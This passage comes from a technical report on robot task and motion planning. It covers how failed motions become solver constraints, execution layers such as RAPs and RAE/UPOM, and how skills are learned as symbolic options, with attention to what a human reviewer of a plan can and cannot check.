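| All before planning | 888 s | Too many possible checks |
| During the symbolic search | 1,007 s | 80 s |
| After each plan, with failures fed back | 2,007 s, 2 timeouts | 1,345 s |
| After planning, with failed plans discarded | 1,716 s, 2 timeouts | 2,434 s, 5 timeouts |

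Checking everything in advance was slightly faster for the carrying problems, which had 29,282 possible checks. Erdem and colleagues could not do this for the walking robot, because its balance depends on the positions of four feet and a center of mass, which gives 10¹⁰ possible checks on a small grid. Feeding failures back solved all 20 walking problems, while discarding failed plans without learning from them left five unsolved. These are grid problems from 2013 and the times are long out of date, but later systems still benefit from feedback.

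### How a failed motion becomes a constraint

*An Incremental Constraint-Based Framework for Task and Motion Planning* (Dantam, Kingston and colleagues, 2018) gives a method for this feedback. The method writes the symbolic problem as one logical formula, with a true-or-false variable for each action at each step, up to a maximum of h steps. The formula requires that a chosen action's precondition holds at its own step and its effect at the next, that only one action happens at a time, that facts stay the same unless an action changes them, and that the goal holds at step h. An SMT solver, which looks for values that make the formula true, then returns a plan or reports that none of that length exists.

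The motion planner tries to find a path for each action in the plan, in order, within a time limit. If it fails on one, the software adds a constraint to the formula and the solver looks for another plan. When the solver runs out of plans, the software removes the added constraints, raises both h and the time limit, and starts a new round. It removes the constraints because the motion planner may have failed only because it needed more time.

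#### A can in front of the block

Suppose block A is at the back of a table under a low cupboard, so the robot's hand can reach it only from the front. A soda can is directly in front of A, at spot-2. Spot-3 is empty, and a cup is farther away. The goal is to put A on a tray.

Nothing rests on A and the hand is empty, so the precondition of pick-up(A) is true. The solver finds no plan of one step. With h = 2 it returns:

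```
pick-up(A)
put-on-tray(A)
```

The motion planner now tries to reach A. Every configuration in which the hand could grasp A collides with the can, and the time runs out. The collision checker has recorded which objects got in the way, in this case only the can. The software adds the constraint

at(can, spot-2)[k] ⟹ ¬pick-up(A)[k], for every step k from 0 to h.

In words, the robot may not pick up A at any step while the can is at spot-2. No other two-step plan reaches the goal, so the software raises h to 3 and tries the direct plan again with more time. It fails again, for the same reason. With h = 4, the solver can return a plan that satisfies the constraint:

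```
pick-up(can)
put-down(can, spot-3)
pick-up(A)
put-on-tray(A)
```

By the third step, the can is at spot-3, so the constraint no longer forbids pick-up(A). The motion planner finds a path for all four steps, which completes the plan.

The retries can waste computing time on a grasp that could never work. If the time limit starts at one second and grows by one second per round, three retries may take 2 + 3 + 4 = 9 seconds.

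#### Why the constraint names only the can

Dantam and colleagues compare this constraint with two weaker ones. The weakest forbids only the exact plan that failed, so the solver could return a plan that moves the cup first and then reaches past the can for A as before. The stronger of the two forbids pick-up(A) in the exact symbolic state where it failed. But moving the cup changes that state, so the solver could still return the same useless plan. Three unrelated objects and ten free spots allow 10 × 9 × 8 = 720 arrangements, and the software might have to fail in each one. The constraint that names only the can covers all 720 after a single failure.

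The constraint is still a guess about the cause. The software records every object that the sampled configurations hit, so the constraint may include the cup too if the arm touched it during the search. The constraint would then apply only while both objects are in their original places, and the solver might waste a round moving the cup.

Dantam and colleagues compared the constraints in simulations with a Baxter robot that could grasp objects from only one side. They show times for the weakest constraint only up to two blocking objects and for the state constraint only up to three, because planning took too long beyond that. With the collision constraint, they could plan with more blocking objects, and motion planning time grew more slowly than exponentially.

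### What the reviewer sees before and after

| | Before the geometric check | After the check |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | pick-up(A), put-on-tray(A) | pick-up(can), put-down(can, spot-3), pick-up(A), put-on-tray(A) |
| Motions | None | A grasp or placement and a path for each step |
| The can | Not mentioned | The robot moves it to spot-3 |

It is better to ask for approval after the check. If the system asks before the check and then replans, the reviewer has approved a plan that the robot will not carry out. For example, a reviewer who approved the two-step plan has not agreed to the robot moving the can, which might be open and full.

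The four-step plan doesn't show why the can has to move, but the constraint does, because it records that pick-up(A) failed while the can was at spot-2. A reviewer who saw the constraint could choose another remedy, such as removing the can by hand. The list of joint angles is much less useful to a person, though software can replay it as an animation.

### Results on robots

*TiPToP* (Shen, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a TAMP system that faces the same problem on a real table. The system takes one stereo image of the scene. Neural networks estimate the objects' shapes and propose grasps, and a vision-language model turns a natural-language instruction into a symbolic goal. In one scene, the goal is to put a package of crackers on each of two trays, but a soda can blocks every grasp on one of the packages. The planner first lists several skeletons, then adjusts a large batch of candidate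 values for each one in parallel on a graphics processor. The skeletons that reach directly for the blocked package fail, but a longer one succeeds because the robot moves the can first.

Shen and colleagues compared TiPToP with π0.5-DROID on the same instructions and starting scenes. π0.5-DROID is a *vision-language-action model* (VLA), a neural network that maps camera images and a verbal instruction to robot motions. Its developers had trained it on 350 hours of demonstrations with this type of robot, whereas TiPToP used no robot training data.

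| Type of task | TiPToP | π0.5-DROID |
|---|---|---|
| Simple pick and place | 22 of 40 | 27 of 40 |
| With distracting objects | 27 of 45 | 12 of 45 |
| Requiring interpretation of the instruction | 26 of 40 | 10 of 40 |
| Several steps | 23 of 40 | 6 of 40 |
| All | 98 of 165 | 55 of 165 |

Planning helped most when the task had several steps. On simple tasks, the VLA's small lead comes from one simulated scene, putting a banana in a bin, where it succeeded in 9 of 10 trials and TiPToP in none. Without that scene, TiPToP leads by 22 to 18 out of 30. The VLA can also try again when a grasp slips, which TiPToP can't. This helped the VLA succeed in all 5 trials of a task with red cubes and distracting objects, while TiPToP succeeded in 1. TiPToP's overall lead varied with who ran the test. On their own robot, TiPToP's developers recorded 28 successes in 40 trials, against 9 for the VLA. An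 outside team recorded 42 successes in 75 trials, against 27 for the VLA. The other 50 trials were in simulation.

Shen and colleagues ran 9,000 episodes on MolmoSpaces, a simulated benchmark, where TiPToP succeeded 46.1% of the time. The next best system that used no training data from the benchmark's simulators reached 41.3%, and the best system that used such data reached 60.1%.

Looking further ahead makes planning slower. In *Embodiment-Aware Planning for Heterogeneous Bimanual Manipulation* (2026), a study of two-armed robots, a planner that considered the whole task succeeded in 72.5% of simulated runs, compared with 20.0% for one that chose only by what the arms could reach at the moment. The whole-task planner took an average of 533 seconds to plan. A version that kept only the most promising options took 91 seconds and succeeded in 65.0% of runs. TiPToP needed 7 to 21 seconds for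 perception and planning in the scenes that Shen and colleagues timed, but most of those scenes involved simpler tasks.

### What the check leaves open

TiPToP fails in about 40% of the trials in the table even though it checks its motions beforehand. In a separate set of 173 trials, Shen and colleagues traced each of the 55 failures to its cause. Grasps that missed or slipped caused 31, and wrong object shapes caused 13. The vision-language model misidentified or mislocated objects in 6 cases, and the planner ran out of time in 5.

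#### Friction and contact

The grasp failures are unsurprising, because a collision check tests whether shapes overlap, not whether the fingers grip A firmly enough to lift it. Garrett and colleagues limit their survey to problems with rigid objects of known shape, a completely known starting state and actions that always have the expected outcome. Under these assumptions, a cup of water counts as a solid body, so a path that tips it over can pass the check. Some planners include more physics. The system in *Kinodynamic Task and Motion Planning using VLM-guided and Interleaved Sampling*, for example, runs each action in a physics simulator before accepting it. This can catch a block that slides out of the hand, if the simulator's values for friction and weight are about right.

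#### Wrong object models

By default, TiPToP represents each object by its convex hull, the shape a tightly stretched wrapper would have. The hull fills in the inner curve of a banana, which Shen and colleagues blame for TiPToP's poor results in the banana scenes. Hulls that are too large can also make objects appear to collide before the robot has moved. TiPToP ignores these initial collisions and, if motion planning still fails, can loosen the thresholds of the collision check. This helps the robot complete tasks, but a "collision-free" plan may then have passed a weaker check than a reviewer would expect. A plan that passed only with loosened thresholds should carry a note saying so.

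#### People and other things that move

TiPToP captures an image of the scene once, plans from it, and executes the whole plan without checking the scene again. If someone puts a hand in the arm's path after the image is taken, the planned motion won't account for it. Checking the plan more thoroughly beforehand wouldn't help, because the hand isn't in the image.

#### Searches that run out of time

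Many motion planners are *probabilistically complete*, meaning that if a path exists, the probability of finding one approaches 1 as the search time grows. If no path exists, they can search forever without proving it. A motion planner's timeout therefore doesn't show that the task is impossible, whereas a symbolic planner's correct report that no plan exists does. The system should report a timeout as "no path found within the time limit" and include the limit.

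Test results can hide this difference. *Search, Ground, Plan* (2026) scores impossible tasks separately, by how often the system commits to no plan. As the paper acknowledges, this score doesn't distinguish a system that recognized the task as impossible from one that exhausted its search or produced no output. A system that gives up too easily would therefore score well on these tasks.

### Plans approved before their motions exist

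The TAMP systems described so far find every motion before the robot starts. This is impossible if block A is in a closed drawer and the camera can't see where it lies. *Task and Motion Planning for Execution in the Real* (Pan, Shome and Kavraki, 2024) presents TAMPER, a system that can leave some motions undecided until execution. It builds on Dantam and colleagues' method, but a step in its plan can have an empty motion, written ∅, if the robot has a *behavior* for that step. Much like the skills described earlier, a behavior is a program that computes the motion during execution from observations of the scene.

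For each step, a test called CANGROUND determines whether the system knows enough to plan a motion. If the test passes, the motion planner looks for a path, and a failure becomes a constraint as before. If the test fails and a behavior is available, the system leaves the motion empty and continues with the next step. Without a behavior, the system rules out the step and asks for another plan. With A in the drawer, the result might be:

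| Step | Motion when the reviewer sees the plan |
|---|---|
| open(drawer) | A path |
| pick-up(A) | ∅ |
| put-on-tray(A) | A path from an assumed starting posture |

The behavior for pick-up(A) will locate A, choose a grasp, plan a path and move, so the grasp is unknown until the behavior runs. The third step is also partly undetermined before execution, because TAMPER has to guess the arm's posture after the gap. During execution, it plans an extra motion to connect the arm's real posture to the path it computed earlier.

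Pan and colleagues tested TAMPER on a Fetch robot, a wheeled base with one arm, against a system that observed the scene again and replanned each time it finished a plan. Both systems solved all ten problems with objects hidden behind one another, but TAMPER took 103 seconds on average and the other system took 148. Ten kitchen problems also involved a drawer and an object that the robot had to push away from a shelf before it could grasp it. TAMPER solved all ten, and the other system solved none because it planned the grasp in advance, based on where it predicted the push would leave the object. The object ended up somewhere else, and the gripper would have hit it if the researchers had let the robot continue. TAMPER's behavior checked where the object was after the push and planned the grasp from that position.

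The empty motions made TAMPER more reliable, because a motion planned from a bad prediction is worse than no motion. They also leave a reviewer with less to check. In the kitchen problems, the robot used behaviors for an average of 2.3 of its 8.4 actions, so more than a quarter had no precomputed motion. To judge such a step, the reviewer would need to know what the behavior is allowed to do, such as how far it may push an object.

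CANGROUND is meant to detect gaps in the system's information, but it may itself be wrong. If it passes a step whose model is inaccurate, the plan contains a motion that appears to have been checked. Space hidden from the camera is a related problem. Pan and colleagues shrink each hidden region before the collision check, because treating all hidden space as solid would rule out many useful motions and treating it as empty would be reckless. A path that passes may therefore run through space that the robot has never seen.

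The list of steps can change too. When a behavior fails, TAMPER adds a constraint and makes a new plan from the current state. In one run, the robot couldn't pick up a small object because two larger ones hid it from the camera. It replanned and moved the front object, failed again, then replanned and moved the middle one. A reviewer who had approved only the first plan would not have seen either move.

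## How an executive turns plan steps into running behavior

The executive is the software that detects when a step has failed, ends it and requests a new plan, as was needed when TAMPER's robot couldn't pick up the small object. In many robots, it also chooses how to refine each step while the robot is working, and so makes decisions that the approved plan left open.

### A layer between planning and control

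Until about 1985, most researchers divided a robot's software into sensing, planning and execution, and considered execution the easy part. Gat explains in *On Three-Layer Architectures* that planning took so long that the world could change before the plan was ready. Also, if a step had an unexpected outcome, the robot carried on with the later steps even though they no longer suited the situation. Gat calls one result "running researcher syndrome", in which somebody has to chase the robot to press its emergency stop.

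In 1986 the roboticist Rodney Brooks introduced subsumption, which connected sensors to motors through layers of simple behaviors, without using plans. Subsumption robots were much faster at avoiding obstacles, but their abilities soon leveled off. The most capable one, Herbert, fetched soda cans in an office, and Gat knows of no record that it ever completed the whole task flawlessly.

Around 1990, at least three groups working more or less independently put a third component between the planner and the controllers. Gat calls this component the sequencer, and it is an executive as this report uses the term.

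| Layer | Gat's name | What it stores | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | Deliberator | Predictions about the future | Slow, so the robot may change behavior several times before an answer arrives |
| Executive | Sequencer | Records of the past | Fairly fast, usually without any search |
| Controllers | Controller | Almost nothing | Fast, with a fixed limit on computing time |

Gat explains this division by the risk that stored information becomes outdated. A controller that stores almost nothing avoids that risk, but it loses track of a wall as soon as the sonar stops detecting it. The executive can keep a record of the wall.

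Alfred, a small wheeled robot that Gat entered in a 1993 contest, split its behavior between a controller and an executive. The controller steered right if an obstacle was on the left, and left if it was on the right. It had no basis for choosing a side when an obstacle was straight ahead, so Gat left that case to the executive, which turned the robot one way and then the other by growing angles until it could move forward. In one event, Alfred had to leave an office through a door that could be in any of three places. The executive tried the places in turn without any planning, moving on whenever a time limit ran out.

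The controllers also added behavior. After hitting something, Alfred backed up for a few seconds, because just stopping would have kept its drive mechanism under strain. Like Shakey's two-foot retreat, this was a good engineering decision that had an effect the plan step doesn't list.

### Following a step through a reactive action package

In *Experiences with an Architecture for Intelligent Reactive Agents*, Bonasso, Firby and colleagues describe 3T, a three-layer system that ran, in whole or in part, on several robots. In their main example, a space station repair robot's plan for one site has four steps: navigate to the site, attach to it, unload a repaired camera, and detach. A single step can involve a lot of work. In one of their projects, unloading an item meant unfastening bolts and changing tools two or three times.

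The executive in 3T carries out each step with a *reactive action package*, or RAP, a format that Firby (1987), in *An Investigation into Reactive Planning in Complex Domains*, had proposed for choosing and monitoring actions during execution. A RAP has a success condition and one or more methods for reaching it. For the block, a RAP in 3T's notation might read:

```
(define-rap (pick-up ?b)
  (succeed (holding ?b))
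  (method
    (context (free-above ?b))
    (task-net
      (sequence
        (t1 (reach-above ?b))
        (t2 (close-from-above ?b)
            (wait-for (holding ?b))))))
  (method
    (context (free-beside ?b))
    (task-net
      (sequence
        (t1 (reach-beside ?b))
        (t2 (close-on-sides ?b)
            (wait-for (holding ?b)))))))
```

The planner finds this program by comparing the desired effect, holding(A), with the success conditions in the library. Bonasso, Kortenkamp and colleagues point out in another version of the same paper that if no RAP has a matching condition, the engineer learns this when defining the plan step. The comparison covers only the success condition, so a RAP that also sweeps B off the table would match just as well.

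Execution then goes roughly like this:

1. The executive compares the context of each method with its memory. If there is free space above A and beside it, both methods qualify. Suppose it takes the grasp from above.
2. It switches on a group of skills, for instance one that follows A in the camera image, one that moves the hand toward A, and one that closes the fingers on contact. It also switches on the signals that will report success or failure.
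3. It waits for a signal and works on other tasks in the meantime. If no signal arrives in time, the action fails.
4. On a success signal, a rule adds holding(A) to the executive's memory. This satisfies the success condition, so the RAP ends and the planner marks the step as complete.
5. After a failure, the executive can try again, with the same method or the other one. A "futility threshold" limits how often it may try each method without success. With two methods and a threshold of three, the robot could grab at A six times to carry out one line of the plan.

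The signal that a step has succeeded depends on the method used to carry it out. *Interfacing the RAP System to Real-Time Control* (Firby, 1993) gives the example of a robot that can grasp a cup by wrapping its fingers around it, pinching the rim or taking the handle. Touch sensors in the palm might confirm a wrapped grasp, while a pinch of the rim would need sensors in the fingertips.

An executive needs a signal for failure as well as success. *Symbolic Action, Behavioral Control and Active Vision* (Firby and Swain, 1991) describes a robot that has to move 10 feet down a hallway only 5 feet long. Its obstacle avoidance stops it at the end, the test for "10 feet traveled" never comes true, and the robot stands there forever. Firby and Swain therefore require every action to signal both success and failure, with a timeout as the fallback. Firby later calls designing such reliable groups of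 skills "a black art". In Firby's view, the hardest part is making the skills maintain the result, such as a firm grip on A, until the executive has started the next group.

#### Decisions that the plan doesn't show

Firby's notation makes it possible to list what the executive settles for itself. The numbers in this table are only examples.

| Decision | For pick-up(A) | Where the engineer sets it |
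|---|---|---|
| Which method to use | A grasp from above or by the sides | Context clauses |
| Which skills run together | Tracking, reaching and closing on contact | Enable clause |
| Which signal counts as success | Pressure on the palm or on the fingertips | Wait-for clause |
| When to stop waiting | After 10 seconds | Timeout clause |
| How often to try again | Three times with each method | Futility threshold |
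| Which task gets the arm | An urgent task can interrupt the grasp | Priorities and suspend clauses |
| Which skills stay on afterward | The camera keeps following A | Disable clause |
| What to record | holding(A) | Memory rules |

When an action ends, the skills it switched on keep running unless the engineer has listed them in the disable clause, so a finished step can still affect the robot's behavior. The executive can also choose the order of some steps, because a 3T plan may leave them unordered.

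An auditor with both the plan and the RAP library can look up most of these decisions, but the plan alone contains none of them. Some robots have no plan to read. Chip, a trash-collecting robot that ran for hours and picked up hundreds of pieces of trash over many trials, used RAPs and skills without a planner.

Memory rules are especially important because the executive acts on its memory. Firby concedes that unexpected events go unnoticed unless they directly affect a task in progress. If the arm knocks B over while picking up A, no rule fires, and the memory still records B as on the table.

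RAPs also choose a method without looking ahead. In the shelf example, where only a side grasp leaves room for the hand, the context clauses given earlier allow a grasp from above, and the robot discovers the problem at the shelf. Bonasso and colleagues acknowledge that the executive lacks this foresight and leave it to the planner. But the planner represents the action only as pick-up(A), so it can't request a particular grasp unless an engineer splits the action, as described in the discussion of soundness.

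### How ROSPlan and PlanSys2 dispatch steps

*Acting and Planning with Hierarchical Operational Models on a Mobile Robot* (Lima, Vinci and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual arrangement on mobile robots. A planner produces a plan from a symbolic description. An execution module then dispatches each action, sending it to the program that performs it. The result of each action determines what the module dispatches next, and a failure triggers replanning.

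ROSPlan executes plan steps within the ROS framework. It stores the symbolic facts in a knowledge base and divides planning and execution among several programs. PlanSys2 reuses part of this design for ROS 2, the framework's successor, and executes plans with *behavior trees*. A behavior tree is a branching program that the robot's software evaluates repeatedly so that it can switch to another branch when one fails. The Embedded Systems Bridge is a Python library that engineers use to link each item of the planning description to a sensor reading or a piece of code.

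All three keep planning knowledge separate from execution knowledge, so an engineer describes pick-up(A) twice, once as preconditions and effects and once as a program. The software uses the link between the two to find which program to start. The link doesn't prove that the program has the listed effects, and if somebody later changes the program, the plans stay the same.

### The case that planning neglected acting

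Ghallab and colleagues argue that this division of labor reflects a bias in the research. The field had produced "numerous planners, but very few actors". An actor is a system that decides both which tasks to do and how to carry them out. They think this is a main reason few practical applications use automated planning.

They also explain how the bias arose. Planning is easy to define and package because a planner takes a problem and returns a plan, and its search speed is easy to improve. Acting is harder to formalize because deciding and moving are difficult to separate. Good predictions about actions are also hard to make, so researchers worked on faster search through abstract descriptions instead of improving the descriptions.

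The best example from Ghallab and colleagues is the car terminal in the port of Bremen, which has over 120,000 storage places. The plan is the same for every car (unload, unpack, store, wait for an order, treat, deliver), so finding it doesn't require a planner. Carrying out a step such as "store" is harder, because it depends on the brand of the car, whether it has arrived damaged and which areas have space. Each ship, gate and storage area has its own procedure, and the management software can't predict how another component will reply to a request. Ghallab and colleagues conclude that much of the refinement has to happen during execution, with planning available at every level of the hierarchy.

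The Bremen example is discouraging for a person who approves plans, because the six-step plan is correct but approving it determines almost nothing about any particular car.

The argument is strongest for open, changing environments. Ghallab and colleagues accept that a machine with a single task or a fixed environment, such as an automated vacuum cleaner, can work without such deliberation. Their position paper is from 2014, so its judgment of how little planners had achieved in practice is dated. But the systems that Lima and colleagues describe still have the separation that Ghallab and colleagues criticize.

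### One set of programs for planning and acting

*Deliberative Acting, Online Planning and Learning with Hierarchical Operational Models* (Patra, Mason and colleagues, 2020) proposes using a single operational model for both planning and acting. The planner predicts what will happen by running the robot's own programs in simulation. With separate models, engineers have to write both, map one onto the other and verify that they agree, which is difficult. A descriptive model alone wouldn't be enough, because it doesn't contain the instructions for acting. Ghallab, Nau and Traverso are co-authors of both this paper and the one by Lima and colleagues.

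#### RAE, the acting engine

The programs are called *refinement methods*. Each one names a task, gives a precondition, and has a body that can contain loops, if-statements, smaller tasks and direct commands to the robot. A method for the task shelve(A) might call pick-up(A) and then put-on-shelf(A). Each of these tasks can have several methods.

RAE, the Refinement Acting Engine, observes the current state, picks an applicable method and runs its body line by line. When it reaches a command, it sends it to the robot and waits for the result. When it reaches a smaller task, it picks a method for that task and runs that method's body in the same way. If a command fails, RAE adds the method to a list of failed ones, observes the state again and looks for another applicable method. If none is left, the task fails and RAE looks for another method for the task above it, so a failed put-on-shelf(A)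 can lead to a different method for all of shelve(A). RAE gives up when it runs out of methods for the top-level task.

After a failure, RAE chooses among the methods that apply now, including any that didn't apply before the failure. This isn't backtracking, because a robot that has dropped A can't return to the moment before it did.

#### UPOM, the planner

Without a planner, RAE uses the first applicable method in an order the engineer has fixed. UPOM replaces this order with *Monte Carlo rollouts*, which are simulated runs with random outcomes. Each rollout starts from a simplified copy of the observed state and follows the same method bodies that RAE would run. Where RAE would send a command to the robot, UPOM draws an outcome from a simulator or a table of probabilities. The rollout ends when the task is complete, something fails, or it reaches a length limit.

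UPOM then scores the rollout. If the aim is reliability, success counts 1 and failure 0, so the average score of a method estimates its probability of success. If the aim is efficiency, a successful rollout scores 1 divided by its total cost. UPOM tries every applicable method at least once. After that, it picks the method m with the highest value of

Q(m) + C √(ln N / N(m)).

Q(m) is the average score of m so far, N(m) is the number of rollouts that used m, and N is the total number of rollouts for the task. The second term is large for methods that UPOM has rarely tried, and the constant C sets its weight. UPOM therefore uses most rollouts on promising methods but still occasionally tries the others.

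UPOM can solve the shelf problem that the RAP fails on. Suppose the grasp from above works 95% of the time and the side grasp works 80% of the time. Suppose also that placing A on the shelf works 90% of the time after a side grasp and never after a grasp from above. An executive that evaluates only pick-up(A) chooses the grasp from above. UPOM's rollouts continue through the rest of shelve(A), so the grasp from above scores 0 and the side grasp scores about 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. RAE therefore picks the side grasp, even though no precondition mentions the shelf.

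Patra and colleagues prove that UPOM's choice approaches the best one as the number of rollouts grows. The proof assumes rollouts of unlimited length, a world that changes only through the robot's actions, and sampled outcomes that match the real probabilities. During execution, RAE tries another method after a failure, but a simulated rollout ends with a score of 0. UPOM can therefore underrate a method that often fails at first but is easy to recover from.

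RAE chooses each method only when it reaches the task, so it doesn't need a complete plan. A reviewer who asked to see the plan before the robot started would get the name of a task, a library of programs and perhaps some simulated runs.

### Six trials with Mobipick

Lima and colleagues report the first use of RAE and UPOM on a physical robot. The robot, Mobipick, has a wheeled base and an arm with a camera. It had to find objects on two tables and bring them to a third, without knowing beforehand where they were. It could use a box on one of the tables to carry several objects at once. For each choice of method, UPOM ran 100 rollouts, which took about a second.

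The score favored valuable objects and early deliveries:

U = Σ R(o) · (c₁ + c₂ e^(−kC)).

Here R(o) is the value of a delivered object o, C is the total cost of the actions up to its delivery, and the constants c₁, c₂ and k determine how quickly the reward falls with delay.

| Trial | Objects collected | Score | Acting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box available | 4 of 4 | 47.45 | 500 s |
| Box removed | 4 of 4 | 32.09 | 549 s |
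| Objects spread out | 2 of 4 | 27.69 | 359 s |
| Arm stopped by a snagged cable | 3 of 4 | 27.49 | 396 s |
| Navigation failed | 3 of 4 | 35.83 | 453 s |
| Object not detected | 3 of 4 | 32.73 | 425 s |

The researchers deliberately removed the box and spread out the objects. They report that the other three problems arose during the trials.

Mobipick recovered well from the navigation failure. After failing three times to reach a table, it switched to another one, then later returned to the first and collected objects there. When the cable from the hand to the onboard computer snagged, the emergency stop halted the robot. An operator stepped in while RAE kept retrying its actions until one succeeded. The retries kept the trial from failing, but a safety reviewer would want to know that the executive keeps sending commands while a person deals with a stopped robot.

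Using the box was another choice that no one had specified. The box was worth nothing in the score, but UPOM selected it because carrying several objects together was faster. A person who had approved only "collect the objects" might not have expected the robot to move the box.

The robot left five objects behind across the six trials, four of them because it failed to detect them. In one trial, the vision software's confidence that it saw the mustard stayed below the threshold of 0.5, so the mustard never entered the state that RAE and UPOM work from. More rollouts wouldn't have helped, because every rollout started from a state without the mustard. Lima and colleagues say their system doesn't yet handle such cases.

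The runs show that the approach can operate on a real robot at a reasonable speed, but six single runs with no other system for comparison don't establish that one shared model works better than two.

#### What the shared model costs

Lima and colleagues write that their design removes the gap between model and implementation but requires more work beforehand. Every command needs a simulated counterpart for the rollouts and a way to detect whether it succeeded on the robot. Experts must also supply its cost and the probabilities of its outcomes. Lima and colleagues accept that these estimates may be inaccurate and ask only that they be realistic enough for comparing methods. That standard is sensible for choosing between two tables, but too weak to support a claim that the robot drops fewer than one object in a thousand.

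Some of the gap also remains, because RAE and UPOM share the methods but each command still has a simulated version and a real one. To simulate reading an object's pose, UPOM checks whether the whole object would be inside the camera's field of view. On the robot, the same command runs a neural network, which can fail to recognize an object in plain sight. The experts allowed for this only through an overall probability of collecting each type of object. The simulated command is therefore a small descriptive model, and an auditor would have to check it against the real command, as they would a PDDL action.

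### One model or two for an auditor

Separate models are much easier to read. The PDDL text for send-payment fits on a few lines, and an accountant could probably follow it after a short explanation. It is also simple enough for formal checks like the test for soundness. But it may be wrong about the code. If the program behind send-payment switches to a second payment service whenever the first is down, nothing requires the PDDL text to reflect that.

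When the planner and actor share programs, the switch to another service is written in the method they both use, so simulated runs will include it whenever the first service fails. But the auditor has to read a program, and Mobipick's methods are ordinary Python code, which can do almost anything. Gat noticed the same trade-off in languages for executives. RAPs have a restricted notation that a planner can work with, while Gat's own Lisp-based language was easier to program in but harder to analyze.

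Simulated runs could make up for some of this. Lima and colleagues already turn UPOM's logs into charts that group identical rollouts and show how often UPOM simulated each sequence and how well it scored. An auditor could read the most common sequences as a sample of what the robot is likely to do. But the charts would be a poor way to find rare accidents. If something goes wrong in 1% of runs, the probability that 100 rollouts all miss it is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. UPOM also samples low-scoring methods less often. And a rollout records only the variables in the model, so it can't show a cup of water spilling if the model doesn't include the cup.

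A shared model has another weakness that its supporters don't discuss. When the planner and the actor use the same program, they share its mistakes. If a method mistakenly leaves a drawer open, UPOM predicts an open drawer and RAE leaves it open, so the prediction matches the result. If someone else wrote a description stating that the drawer ends up closed, comparing it with the method would expose the error.

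An auditor would therefore probably do better to let the robot plan with its operational programs and keep a short symbolic description as a check on them. Software could run each program many times in simulation, apply the abstraction function to the states before and after, and report every fact that changed but isn't in the listed effects. Ghallab and colleagues suggest deriving the description from the program automatically, which they list as an open problem.

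## Learning what a skill requires and what it changes

An engineer who writes a skill by hand can read the program and list what the skill needs and what it changes. A learned skill is usually a neural network, and reading its weights reveals almost nothing about either, so the symbolic description has to come from the skill's behavior. The engineer runs the skill from many starting states, records where it worked and what changed, and turns the records into preconditions and effects.

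### Options

In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial, error and reward, researchers often model a skill as an *option*. An option o has three parts:

- a policy π_o, which gives a motor command for each detailed state
- an initiation set I_o, which contains the detailed states where the robot can start the skill
- a termination condition β_o(x), which is the probability that the skill stops when it reaches state x

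Konidaris, Kaelbling and Lozano-Perez (2018), in *From Skills to Symbols*, asked what a symbolic description must contain for a planner to tell whether any given sequence of options will run. It needs the initiation set of each option, which they call its precondition, and a way to compute the option's *image*. The image of o from a set of states X contains every state the robot might end up in:

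Im(X, o) = { x′ : P(x′ | x, o) > 0 for some x in X }.

To check a plan o₁, …, oₙ that starts somewhere in the set Z₀, the planner computes Zⱼ = Im(Zⱼ₋₁, oⱼ) for one step after another. The plan is certain to run if and only if

Zⱼ₋₁ ⊆ I_oⱼ for every j from 1 to n.

The goal counts as a final option that does nothing and can start only in a goal state. Because the condition is necessary and sufficient, any other correct test must be equivalent to it.

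Suppose a learned pick-up(A) sometimes grasps A from above and sometimes by its sides, and the next step is put-on-shelf(A). The image of pick-up(A) contains states with either grasp, but the robot can start put-on-shelf(A) only from a side grasp. The image is therefore not a subset of the initiation set, and the plan fails the test. The plan would have passed the angelic test, which assumes that the planner picks the grasp, when in this case the network does.

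The result also means that a robot's skills determine which symbols its planner needs. In an example from Konidaris and colleagues, a robot has to fetch a key and open a lock. If it has skills for approaching the key, approaching the lock, picking up the key and using it, the planner needs only four true-or-false facts. The same four work whether the robot is a dot on a small grid or a machine with cameras and motors. Engineers don't have to invent the symbols, but symbols derived from skills only have to predict whether a plan can be carried out. If no skill's initiation set depends on whether the cup has spilled, and the goal doesn't mention spilling, the planner needs no symbol for a spill.

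### From certainty to probability

Few learned skills are certain to work, so Konidaris, Kaelbling and Lozano-Perez (2015), in *Symbol Acquisition for Probabilistic High-Level Planning*, replace the sets with probabilities. Pre(o, x) is now the probability that o can start in x, and Z is a probability distribution over detailed states. The image becomes

Im(o, Z)(x′) = ∫ P(x′ | x, o) Pre(o, x) Z(x) dx / ∫ Pre(o, x) Z(x) dx.

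The denominator is the overall probability that the skill can start. Dividing by it restricts the image to the runs in which the skill did start. The probability that the whole plan runs is a product with one factor per step:

P(plan runs) = ∏ⱼ ∫ Pre(oⱼ, x) Zⱼ₋₁(x) dx.

A long plan can fail often even when each of its skills is reliable. Suppose the first step of a ten-step plan can certainly start, each step leaves the next one's precondition true with probability 0.95, and the last step reaches the goal with the same probability. The plan then succeeds with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%.

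A skill that worked in 95 of 100 trials has an estimated success rate of 0.95, but its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.89 to 0.98. Ten steps would all succeed 31% of the time at the lower rate and 82% of the time at the higher rate.

#### When steps depend on one another

Multiplying is correct only if each 0.95 applies to the states that the earlier steps produce, which is why the formula contains Zⱼ₋₁. A tester who measures each step separately and multiplies the results can get a number that is far too high or far too low.

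Suppose one block in twenty is greasy, and all ten steps fail with a greasy block and work with a dry one. Each step succeeds 95% of the time, and so does the whole plan. Suppose instead that at most one step fails in any run. The ten failure rates of 5% then add up, and the plan succeeds only 50% of the time. A tester who knows only the ten rates can conclude only that the plan's success rate is between 50% and 95%.

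Testing skills under different conditions can be even more misleading. Suppose pick-up(A) and put-on-shelf(A) each succeed in 95% of their tests, but an engineer places A in the hand by its sides before each test of put-on-shelf(A). Both results are accurate, and multiplying them gives a 90% success rate for the sequence. But if 70% of pick-up(A)'s successful grasps are from above, and put-on-shelf(A) fails with those grasps, the sequence succeeds only 0.95 × 0.3 × 0.95, or about 27%, of the time.

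### The subgoal assumption and partitioning

Computing the image for every possible starting distribution is difficult. It becomes easy if the outcome doesn't depend on where the skill started, so that Im(o, Z) = Eff(o) for every Z. Researchers call this a *subgoal option*. Andersen and Konidaris (2017), in *Active Exploration for Learning Symbolic Representations*, give the example of walking to your kitchen, which has the same result wherever you set out. With such skills, a planner needs only one number for each ordered pair:

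G(oᵢ, oⱼ) = ∫ Pre(oⱼ, x) Eff(oᵢ)(x) dx.

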